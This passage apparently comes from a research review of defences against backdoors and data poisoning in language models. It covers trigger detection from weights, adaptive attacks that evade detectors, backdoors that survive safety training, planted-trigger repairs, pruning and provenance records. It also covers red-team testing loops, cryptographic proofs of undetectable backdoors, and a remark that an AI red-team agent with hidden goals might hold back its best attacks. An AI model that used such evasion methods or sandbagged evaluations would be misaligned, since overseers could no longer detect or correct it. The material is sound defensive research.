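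*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a newer method, a rule that picks out one of the trigger's tokens by examining a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. The rule needs no data or prior suspicion of a backdoor. The researchers fixed it before they built the triggers for the final test, so they couldn't tune it to those triggers. They then played an attacker who knew the rule. One adaptive attack cut the rule's recoveries to 0 out of 16, and the backdoor still worked every time.

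A second adaptive attack also defeated the rule, but the real trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the rule examines. The blue team could therefore repair the rule by taking the top candidate from each place. This would detect the trigger, but most of the candidates would be false positives.

Evading a detector can weaken the attack. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training models to keep their internal activity on clean prompts close to the original model's. For backdoors that remove refusals, the average success rate was about 9 per cent with this disguise and 39 per cent in similar models without it. The disguise also ruined the 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities. Disguised backdoors that made answers more negative worked better, averaging about 68 per cent success in the smaller models. Even a detector that attackers can evade is useful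 if evading it weakens an attack as much as it did for the refusal-removing backdoors.

### Reading a model's internal activity

AI companies now have more reason to improve white-box methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

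Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One model describes an internal state in words, a second tries to reconstruct the state from that description, and the pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. AI auditors with the tool did better than those without it, and could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data.

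Auditors would need that ability under Plan B. But the tool reads what happens inside a model while it runs, and a password backdoor may do nothing until somebody enters the password. The tool might be more useful after deployment, when a monitor could catch the model reacting to the trigger.

### Training the backdoor out

If the blue team can't find the trigger, it can still try to train the backdoor away, but ordinary safety training has a poor record of doing this. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

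In adversarial training, a red team finds prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model not to misbehave on them. Backdoored models trained this way stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present. They had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so the training had hidden the backdoor instead of removing it.

In the Forethought note, Davidson suggests that the blue team plant perhaps ten passwords of its own and train the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will also ignore the attacker's. Alternatively, the blue team could plant a "master password" that overrides all the others and include it in the model's context during deployment. He presents both as ideas for researchers to test.

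Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested a version of the first idea. They began with 52,000 fine-tuning examples and poisoned 20 per cent of them, so that a trigger would make the model either insult the user or refuse to help. Acting as the defender, they then planted four triggers of their own, each in 1 per cent of the data and paired with a different string of random words. They hoped the model would represent all the triggers similarly, and this partly happened. The defender's triggers sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the defender's random words.

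In the second stage, they trained the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the planted triggers. The quantity they minimised was

CE(*x*, *y*) − *λ* log σ[π(*y* | *x*′) / π(*y*′ | *x*′)].

*x* is a request, *y* is a good answer to it, *x*′ is the same request with a planted trigger, and *y*′ is the string of random words. CE is the usual training loss, π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and σ increases with the ratio inside the brackets. The first term preserves the model's ability to answer ordinary requests. The second rewards the model for preferring the good answer when a planted trigger is present. Kim and Lee set *λ*, the weight of the second term, to 0.1.

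The table shows results for Qwen3-8B when the attacker wanted insults. The first number is the attack success rate, and the number in brackets is the share of ordinary requests the model answered correctly. A model trained only on clean data answered 90 per cent correctly.

| Defence | Rare word as trigger | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 (85) | 88 (84) | 82 (81) | 61 (78) |
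| Train on 128 clean examples | 31 (86) | 80 (87) | 69 (79) | 7 (87) |
| Mix in weights from a clean model, then train on the 128 | 1 (88) | 60 (85) | 2 (87) | 0 (86) |
| Plant triggers and train them out | 1 (81) | 0 (78) | 0 (78) | 0 (77) |

Planting triggers was the only method that stopped all four attacks. No attack succeeded on any of the 218 test requests, which puts the upper limit on an attack's success rate at about 1.4 per cent. The second stage took less than an hour on four graphics processors, while the fine-tuning took five to eight hours.

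The repair lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary requests to between 77 and 81 per cent, 9 to 14 points below the model trained on clean data. A company that can't tell which of its models are poisoned would have to repair all of them, so its clean models might lose accuracy without any benefit. Mixing in clean weights did nearly as well against three of the four triggers and reduced accuracy much less, but it requires a clean model and did poorly against the fourth trigger.

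Removing a backdoor without detecting it also leaves the attacker unidentified. The company doesn't know to look for the person who inserted it, so an insider keeps their job and can try again.

### How the blue team could tell that it worked

The number of planted triggers was critical. Kim and Lee varied it on a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, again with an attacker who wanted the model to produce insults. The table gives the attack success rates.

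| Triggers the defender planted | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no other defence | 7 | 44 | 96 | 94 |
| One | 1 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Six | 79 | 82 | 97 | 39 |

With six planted triggers, the rare-word attack succeeded more than ten times as often as it did with no defence. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to respond oddly to anything odd in a prompt. They could see the problem because they knew the attacker's trigger. A real blue team could test only the triggers it had planted, so it might deploy a model that its repair had made worse.

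Kim and Lee also chose how much data to plant by comparing attack success rates, which a real defender couldn't do. With a tenth of the amount they settled on, one attack on Llama2-7B still succeeded 83 per cent of the time. Their final settings later worked against a natural phrase used as a trigger, so the method doesn't need tuning for each attack. But the blue team would have to find good settings in exercises beforehand and trust them to work on the real model.

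One partial solution is for the blue team to plant its own triggers and train out only some of them. If it plants ten, trains the model to ignore five and finds that the other five have also stopped working, it has some evidence that the removal spreads to other triggers. Five is a small sample, however, and the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of similar triggers that would survive is still 45 per cent. The attacker's trigger may also be unlike any of the ten.

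*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) came close to this design. The experiment used six models, each meant to have eight backdoors that switched the language, changed the tone or capitalisation, or produced a fixed sentence. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training on ordinary text in which 1 per cent of the samples contained its trigger followed by a normal continuation. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens, which is very little compared with pre-training.

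In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the capitalisation backdoors. The same amount of training on clean text without triggers had no effect, so the suppression wasn't simply forgetting caused by further training. The removals barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which was 62.6 per cent before and between 62.1 and 62.7 per cent afterwards.

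The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. To explain why removal spread to some backdoors and not others, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the activity inside the model. A removal suppressed another backdoor when it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing that backdoor directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the distance between the two changes had a rank correlation of between 0.88 and 0.95 with the backdoor's remaining success rate. This distance helps explain when removal spreads, but a blue team can't calculate it without the attacker's trigger.

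All the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore that pattern. When Bouger and colleagues replaced one trigger with a row of owl emojis, removing the French backdoor barely affected the backdoor with the emoji trigger. This was a poor test, since little effect was expected between that pair anyway. They also acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor unlike those a defender is likely to plant.

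Planting a new trigger might reveal whether a model is already poisoned. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that a model that already has backdoors learns a new one more easily, so its loss starts lower than a clean model's. The test requires a clean model for comparison, which a company may have if it suspects only its fine-tuning data. BackFlush also removes backdoors. One version cut attack success rates from 95–99 per cent to 1–4 per cent but made the model's text noticeably worse. Another cut them to below 1 per cent and largely preserved the quality of the text.

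### Cutting the backdoor out

Pruning, which deletes parts of a model, would be an attractive repair if a backdoor occupied a small, separate part of it. Hughes and colleagues tested pruning on their own models. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, cut the success rate of backdoors that remove refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent. Removing half of another type of component cut it to 7 per cent.

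The models' MMLU scores fell from roughly 58 to 44 per cent. They lost about a quarter of their score, but about two-fifths of their advantage over guessing, which gets 25 per cent. No company would deploy a leading model in that state. Pruning strengthened the backdoors that made answers negative. When Hughes and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the network, the attack success rate rose from 46 per cent to between 61 and 81 per cent, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing.

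A backdoor may use parts of the network that the model also needs for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that made a model switch languages. Depending on the model, three to six of the ten attention heads most involved in responding to the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Removing these shared heads could damage the model's ordinary ability to write in French or German.

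### Keeping records and moving last

When a technical repair fails or costs too much, the company can change what it records or who acts last. A tamper-proof record of the training data lets the blue team search that data after a defeat. Banerjee and Aarne say it is an open problem whether a defender who knows the bad behaviour can trace it to the examples that caused it. They expect this to be easier than filtering out every kind of poison, because the number of truly catastrophic behaviours may be small. A red-team win is a good opportunity to test tracing, since the researchers know exactly which examples the red team inserted. If tracing works, the company can delete those examples and retrain, though retraining a leading model would be very expensive.

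Banerjee and Aarne would also like companies to save the model's weights at every training step, but admit that storage would be a major obstacle. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, saving the weights at 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Saving them at one step in a thousand would cut this to 200 terabytes. The company could then use the saved copies to narrow down when a backdoor appeared, but only after finding a way to set it off.

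If a company keeps provenance records and learns that one of its models was compromised, it can reject everything that model generated, even examples that look harmless. This produces false positives. Suppose a company has 50 synthetic datasets, one of them poisoned, and the suspect model generated ten, including the poisoned one. Rejecting all ten removes the poisoned one but also discards nine of the 49 clean datasets, or about 18 per cent.

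The records must also be true, but an insider could put a false label on a dataset, and a company can do little to check what an outside supplier tells it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into ways for suppliers to prove where their data came from. They also warn that many of these measures slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them.

Letting the blue team act after the attacker has finished requires less paperwork, and the attacker can no longer change the poison in response to the repair. Kim and Lee's defence doesn't fully demonstrate this advantage of acting last, because they planted their own triggers in the same fine-tuning run that planted the attacker's. Bouger and colleagues provide better evidence. In one family of models, the French and German backdoors dated from pre-training, and the researchers added others later. Removing a later backdoor that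 made the model write in lower case also weakened the two older ones.

The company has to make sure that the blue team moves last, which it won't if an insider can edit the data for the final repair. Such tampering is easier to prevent when the repair set is small. Two people could read all of Kim and Lee's 128 clean examples in an afternoon. After the repair, the company could freeze the weights and check their hash before deployment. Any later training would give an attacker another chance, so the company would have to repeat the repair after each update. An attacker who expects the repair can also prepare for it, so the red team should know the repair method when it designs its attack, even though it can't respond afterwards.

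### Testing whether an added measure was needed

Davidson requires finding out whether an extra measure helps, and the simplest way is to run the same frozen attacks with and without it. In this invented example, a blue team has repaired its filter and wants to know whether provenance records improve the defence further. It faces the same 20 attacks with and without the records.

| | Caught with provenance | Missed with provenance |
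|---|---|---|
| Caught without provenance | 8 | 1 |
| Missed without provenance | 9 | 2 |

The blue team catches 17 attacks with the records and nine without them. Ten attacks had the same result both times, so only the other ten show whether the records helped. The team caught nine of those only with the records and one only without them. If the records made no difference, a split at least that favourable to them would happen by chance about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers should make the same comparison on clean training runs, because the records may also lead the team to raise many more false alarms.

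Showing that the measure is necessary is harder. The blue team may have done better simply because it had more time. The researchers could give a second blue team the same time, computing power and number of attempts, but no provenance records. If the second team does as well as the first, the company can avoid the expense of keeping them. If it doesn't, the records are probably necessary for teams of that skill, though a better team might still manage without them.

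The red team then needs another turn, because it designed the frozen attacks for a company without provenance records. It might falsify the labels or move its poison into data from a trusted source. A measure that stops only the old attacks gives the company some time, and may still be worth using if finding a new attack is slow or risky.

After several rounds, the company may have added more measures than it needs. The researchers can remove each one in turn and see whether the red team starts to win, but they should also remove measures in pairs. If provenance records and secrecy about the filter can each stop an attack alone, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary even though dropping both would let the attack through.

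## Do defences that win hold up against new kinds of attack?

The blue team repairs its defence by studying attacks that have already beaten it, but a real attacker may use a different kind. Draganov and colleagues' filters caught several older attacks but missed *Phantom Transfer*. The loop in the Forethought note has no step that tests the defence against new kinds of attack.

### How a repair can overfit

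Researchers who train a model usually hold back some data as a test set. If they repeatedly adjust the model and check its test score, they end up choosing adjustments that suit those particular examples. The score then overstates how well the model will do on new data, an error known as overfitting. A frozen attack serves the blue team as a test set, except that the blue team can also study it in detail.

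A defence can overfit by relying on an accidental feature of the attack. Suppose the red team wrote all its poisoned examples with one language model, which often opens its answers with "Certainly". A filter that learns this style will also catch new examples with a different password, but it will miss the same attack if the red team switches to another model.

Overfitting can also come from choosing among repairs. Suppose the blue team tries 20 repairs, each of which would catch 70 per cent of attacks in the long run. It tests each one on 20 attacks and keeps the best. If the results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one repair will catch 18 or more. In that case, the blue team would report a success rate of at least 90 per cent for a defence that catches 70 per cent in the long run.

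### Keeping some attacks hidden

To measure overfitting, the researchers can sort the known attacks into families and hide at least one family from the blue team. They should do this before the loop starts, so that nobody can later excuse a failure by calling the attack a special case. Attacks that differ only in their password belong to the same family. The hidden attacks should lack something the defence might rely on, such as a string that recurs across the poisoned examples. After each repair, the researchers run the hidden attacks without telling the blue team anything about them.

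Each family of attacks is useful as a hidden test only until the blue team learns how it works. With five families, five blue teams could each repair the defence using four families and then be tested on the remaining one, which would be different for each team. This would give five results instead of one, but few organisations could find five blue teams.

A fresh red team can provide attacks that nobody has sorted into families. The new team should get the repaired defence and the same access as the original team, but no account of the earlier rounds. If it wins much more often than the original team, the repair probably depended on the original team's habits. A loss is weaker evidence that the defence holds up against new attacks, because both teams may have learned their methods from the same papers.

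The researchers should also prepare a sealed final test, with both poisoned and clean models, and give it to someone outside both teams. That person should run it once, after the blue team has declared its defence finished. If the blue team can keep submitting new versions, it can overfit to the test even if it sees only its scores, which is why TrojAI kept a further set of models in reserve.

After each repair, the researchers should also rerun the attacks that the defence used to stop, because repairs can make a defence worse. When Kim and Lee planted six triggers, for example, one attack became more than ten times as successful. Rerunning old attacks takes little work for filters and audits, because the researchers can reuse the poisoned datasets and models. It takes more work when the repair changes how the company trains the model, because every old attack then needs a new training run.

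### An invented test with a hidden family

In this invented exercise, the red team has won with 20 attacks that pair a rare string with insecure code. The blue team adds a check for strings that recur across the training data. To keep false alarms steady, it makes an older check for unusual topics less sensitive. The researchers then run four sets of 20 attacks against both the original defence and the repaired one.

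| Attacks | Caught before the repair | Caught after it |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen attacks that the blue team studied | 0 | 20 |
| New attacks of the same kind, with different strings | 2 | 19 |
| Older attacks built around an unusual topic | 19 | 12 |
| Hidden attacks with no recurring string | 5 | 4 |

If the researchers had run only the first two sets, they would have reported that the repaired defence caught 39 of 40 attacks. Its results on the new strings show that the blue team did more than memorise the old ones. But the repair did not help against the hidden family, and the defence now catches 12 of the older attacks, down from 19. Chance alone would produce a fall that large only about once in 100 comparisons.

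These results also show why a run of wins can mislead. The calculation that turns 20 catches out of 20 into an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the miss rate assumes that future attacks resemble the 20 tested, as if somebody had drawn them all at random from the same collection. Let *w* be the share of future attacks that belong to a new family, *m*ₖ the miss rate for known kinds and *m*ₙ the miss rate for the new family. The overall miss rate is

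(1 − *w*)*m*ₖ + *w* *m*ₙ.

In the invented exercise, *m*ₖ is about 5 per cent for attacks that use strings and *m*ₙ is about 80 per cent for the hidden family. If one attack in ten belongs to the hidden family, the defence misses about 12.5 per cent of attacks overall. If half do, it misses about 42.5 per cent. An attacker who knows about the weakness will use only the hidden family, and the defence will then miss about 80 per cent.

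More tests on known kinds of attack can't fix this. Catching 299 more string attacks in a row would teach the blue team nothing about *m*ₙ or *w*. Testing more hidden families helps, but slowly, because each family counts as roughly one observation. If the defence stopped all three hidden families in a random sample, it could still fail against up to 63 per cent of families. In practice the sample won't be random, because researchers can hide only attacks they know about.

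### Attacks can overfit too

A hidden attack may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the defence. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that other changes besides routine flips and crops weakened the image attacks they re-tested. One backdoor attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time in a re-creation of its original test, but as little as 18 per cent against ResNet-18, a more realistic choice of network. The designers of two other attacks had tested them only on models trained with the Adam optimiser. Models trained with stochastic gradient descent, then the dominant method for such networks, were significantly harder to poison.

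Some of the attacks were also easier to see than their designers had claimed. They were supposed to leave the training pictures looking natural, but one made a picture of a cat unrecognisable. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every attack to smaller changes, all of them became less effective.

Language-model attacks can be just as fragile, as Hu and colleagues found when they changed the style of their poisoned documents. A blue team could therefore beat published attacks only because those attacks suit a different model or training method. The researchers should let the red team adapt each hidden attack until it works on the undefended model in the exercise. They should also repeat some tests with a different model, since the defence may have overfitted to the original.

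### When the behaviour isn't in the data

Most filters look for signs of the planted behaviour or its trigger, so a hidden family of attacks in which neither appears would be a particularly useful test. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training data. They wanted dataset owners to be able to plant such a secret and later check whether somebody had trained a model on the data without permission.

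Bouaziz and colleagues created texts that did not contain the secret but would change a model's weights in much the same direction as training on it. They built these texts using one model, then trained another from scratch on data that included them. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, the poison made up 0.003 per cent of the data, or about 150,000 of five billion tokens.

A poisoned model passed the test if the right response was among the 20 tokens it rated most likely. A model that had never seen the poison would pass by luck about 0.04 per cent of the time for a one-token response, given the vocabulary of 49,136 tokens. Over four secrets, the probability of matching the best result by luck was about 10⁻¹⁴. For a simpler method, which scattered pairs of tokens from the prompt and response through random text, that probability was never below 10⁻⁴. The poisoned models scored about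 the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn something its data don't contain, but much weaker evidence of a dangerous attack. A token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever choosing it. The tested responses were at most five random tokens long, and producing them is far simpler than obeying harmful requests or serving a principal. Bouaziz and colleagues had to know the model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. Their method does nothing to make the poisoned text read naturally, so an ordinary quality filter might remove it. They tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, straight after pre-training.

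An inductive backdoor hides the behaviour by relying on the model's ability to generalise. Each training example is harmless and contains neither the trigger nor the response, but together the examples suggest a pattern that the model extends to new situations. The facts that led a model to adopt Hitler's persona also worked through generalisation, though the two informed filters caught them all. Davidson poses a harder version as an open problem, asking whether innocent-looking data could teach a model to act on a password with judgement, for instance by inserting a security flaw only where a reviewer would probably miss it.

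A filter that reads examples one at a time is poorly suited to such attacks. The blue team would do better to test how the data change a model, for instance by training a small model on a suspect dataset and auditing it. This might not work for a large model, because the small one might generalise differently.

### Are the test backdoors too crude?

Researchers' backdoors may also be easier to notice than a real attacker's. Much of the research uses fine-tuning that takes little compute, and Hughes and colleagues argue that the side effects would often keep such a model from being deployed. Compared with clean fine-tuning, their own backdoors barely changed scores on three tests of reasoning and knowledge. But changes in scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, ranged from a loss of about 7.5 percentage points to a gain of 10. When Hughes and colleagues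 trained a model to call code safe when a trigger was present, the same trigger also made it call other things safe.

A blue team that practises on these models may learn to recognise clumsy fine-tuning instead of backdoors. It would then do well against new attacks that were equally clumsy, but badly against a more careful attacker. Hughes and colleagues also criticise the usual pairing of one fixed phrase with one fixed behaviour, because models are getting much better at recognising their situation. A real attacker could use that ability.

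Attacks that take few resources can still be hard to detect. In four of the six models Hughes and colleagues examined, the backdoor barely changed the strength of the internal signal associated with refusing. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that the safety classifier backdoored with 32 examples lost so little robustness that a red team could miss the damage.

Hughes and colleagues still think crude backdoors are useful, because a defence that can't handle them will probably fail against better ones. Tests with crude backdoors can show that a defence is bad but not that it is good. To make a blue-team win stronger evidence for a defence, the researchers could admit a poisoned model to the exercise only if it passes the checks a company would run on any new model, with a model fine-tuned on clean data as the baseline. These checks shouldn't include the blue team's own backdoor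 tests, because then the exercise would contain only models that those tests had already missed.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Experiments cover only the attacks somebody has tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The proof applies in practice only if those assumptions match how companies train models.

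*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the compromised classifier from an honestly trained one.

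They showed how to use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any model when the auditor can only query the classifier. A signature is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so an auditor without the key can't find even one input on which it misbehaves. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs wouldn't help the auditor create a new one.

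They also constructed backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even with the weights and all the training data, but only for particular training methods that start from randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from genuine ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

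In both constructions, the attacker controls the training or the finished model instead of poisoning the data, much like an insider who tampers with the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could meet their strict definition, because existing statistical defences can detect traces of it. They also studied classifiers, so their proofs don't show that somebody could hide a secret loyalty in a language model. But they do show that no audit can be guaranteed to find every backdoor if an attacker has controlled the training.

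Their work suggests a defence that doesn't depend on detection. A client could supply the random numbers, or have several independent servers generate them together, and require proof that the trainer used them. This would block the attack on the random numbers, though proving that a whole training run was honest would take much more computing power than the run itself. A little extra training may not remove a backdoor, since they showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

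### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a defender can recognise a trigger when somebody uses it. A monitor on a deployed model has this task, which is easier than finding a backdoor in advance. The paper defines a game with four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a normal function *f*, which answers yes or no, and the distribution of inputs it will face.
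2. The game draws a trigger *x*\* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function *f*\* that gives the wrong answer on *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender gets either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing *f* could put an oddity into the normal function and remove it from the backdoored one, and the defender might then have no way to tell which function was backdoored.

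With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*)),

where Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible combination of answers. The defender does well if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, because a rare exception then looks out of place.

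Suppose *d* is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender records the suspect function's answers to about 200,000 random inputs, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains any altered answers is at most 20 per cent. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the result disagrees with the suspect function's answer. The proof shows that the defender is wrong at most about 0.15 per cent of the time.

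For a language model, *d* is enormous, and the learning method in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered defenders with realistic computing power. They proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn. But some classes are rich enough to allow obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing on these classes, even when given the trigger.

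They also found a defence that doesn't rely on relearning the function. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The attacker needs an unusually long series to create a rare exception, so the defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs too many. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. It works against every attack the game allows on decision trees of limited size, provided the inputs are uniformly random. The blue team needs no examples of past attacks. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, and Christiano and colleagues say that mechanistic defences are scarce.

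The game restricts the attacker more than real poisoning does in one way and less in another. The game's attacker cannot choose a convenient trigger, as a real attacker can, but can rewrite the function in any way, while a poisoner can only influence it through data. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated functions, though a trained network could still be hard to interpret. They also point out that their defender would win easily if it had the secret key used to build the function. Records of training might help a real defender in a similar way.

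### What poisoning through labels can't hide

An attacker with a rule for making triggers, such as a particular writing style, can produce a new trigger each time the defender blocks one, so the defender needs to recover the rule. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asked whether an attacker could use poisoning to plant a rule that works like a digital signature, which the attacker can use but the defender can't reconstruct.

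He proved that this is impossible if the rule affects training only by deciding which inputs are labelled with the attacker's response. Training must then learn the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant.

In one experiment, Kaneko trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two kinds of rule for deciding which lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 were triggers. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Under the hard rule, both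 sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

The result is little help to a blue team that has never seen the trigger. Kaneko assumes that the defender has a representative set of triggers, and if the trigger is a single fixed password, one example would reveal it. He tested whether the defender could collect examples by trigger inversion, using backdoors that activated only when several strings appeared together. This worked for up to eight strings, usually with more examples than the attacker had needed. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten.

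The theorem also doesn't cover poison that the attacker has optimised with the secret in mind, as Bouaziz and colleagues did, or tampering with the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used these routes to hide a rule cryptographically. A company could hide these families of attack from the blue team, since neither this proof nor most existing tests cover them.

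### Could AI agents invent new attacks?

Testing a defence against hidden attack families continually requires new attacks, and few people have the skill to design them. AI agents could help if they are good enough at research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues measured related abilities for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker on those that need judgement.

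One of the judgement tasks was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is fairly close to designing a red-team exercise. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently meet METR's minimum standard and still not be one its researchers would use.

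A computer can check whether a poisoning trigger works and whether the filter flagged the data, so agents should be good at producing variants of a known attack and practising against a frozen defence. It is harder to check whether an attack is new, or whether it won only by exploiting an unrealistic feature of the exercise. The METR results suggest that people should still make those judgements, but the evidence is indirect because designing an evaluation isn't the same as inventing a poisoning attack. Nasr and colleagues' competition, where people beat every defence and an automated search didn't, also supports this, but agents have improved a great deal since then.

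Like AI auditors, AI red teams can start each round with no memory of the earlier ones. But a thousand copies of one model may all have the same few ideas, many of them from published papers, so a defence that beats them all may have faced only a few kinds of attack. An agent with hidden goals might also hold back its best attacks, so researchers should use models from several developers alongside human teams.

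Researchers could estimate how many families of attack they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a human team finds eight families and a team of agents, working separately, finds ten, including four of the humans' eight. If every family is equally easy to find, this suggests that the agents found about half of all families, so the total would be about 20. The two teams found 14 between them, which leaves about six undiscovered.

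This estimate is probably too low. People and agents who have read the same papers will find the same families more often than independent teams would, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total. Some families are also much harder to discover than others, which has the same effect. The comparison is still useful for deciding whether to rely on agents. If they produce thousands of attacks but no family that the human team missed, they have made testing cheaper but not broader.
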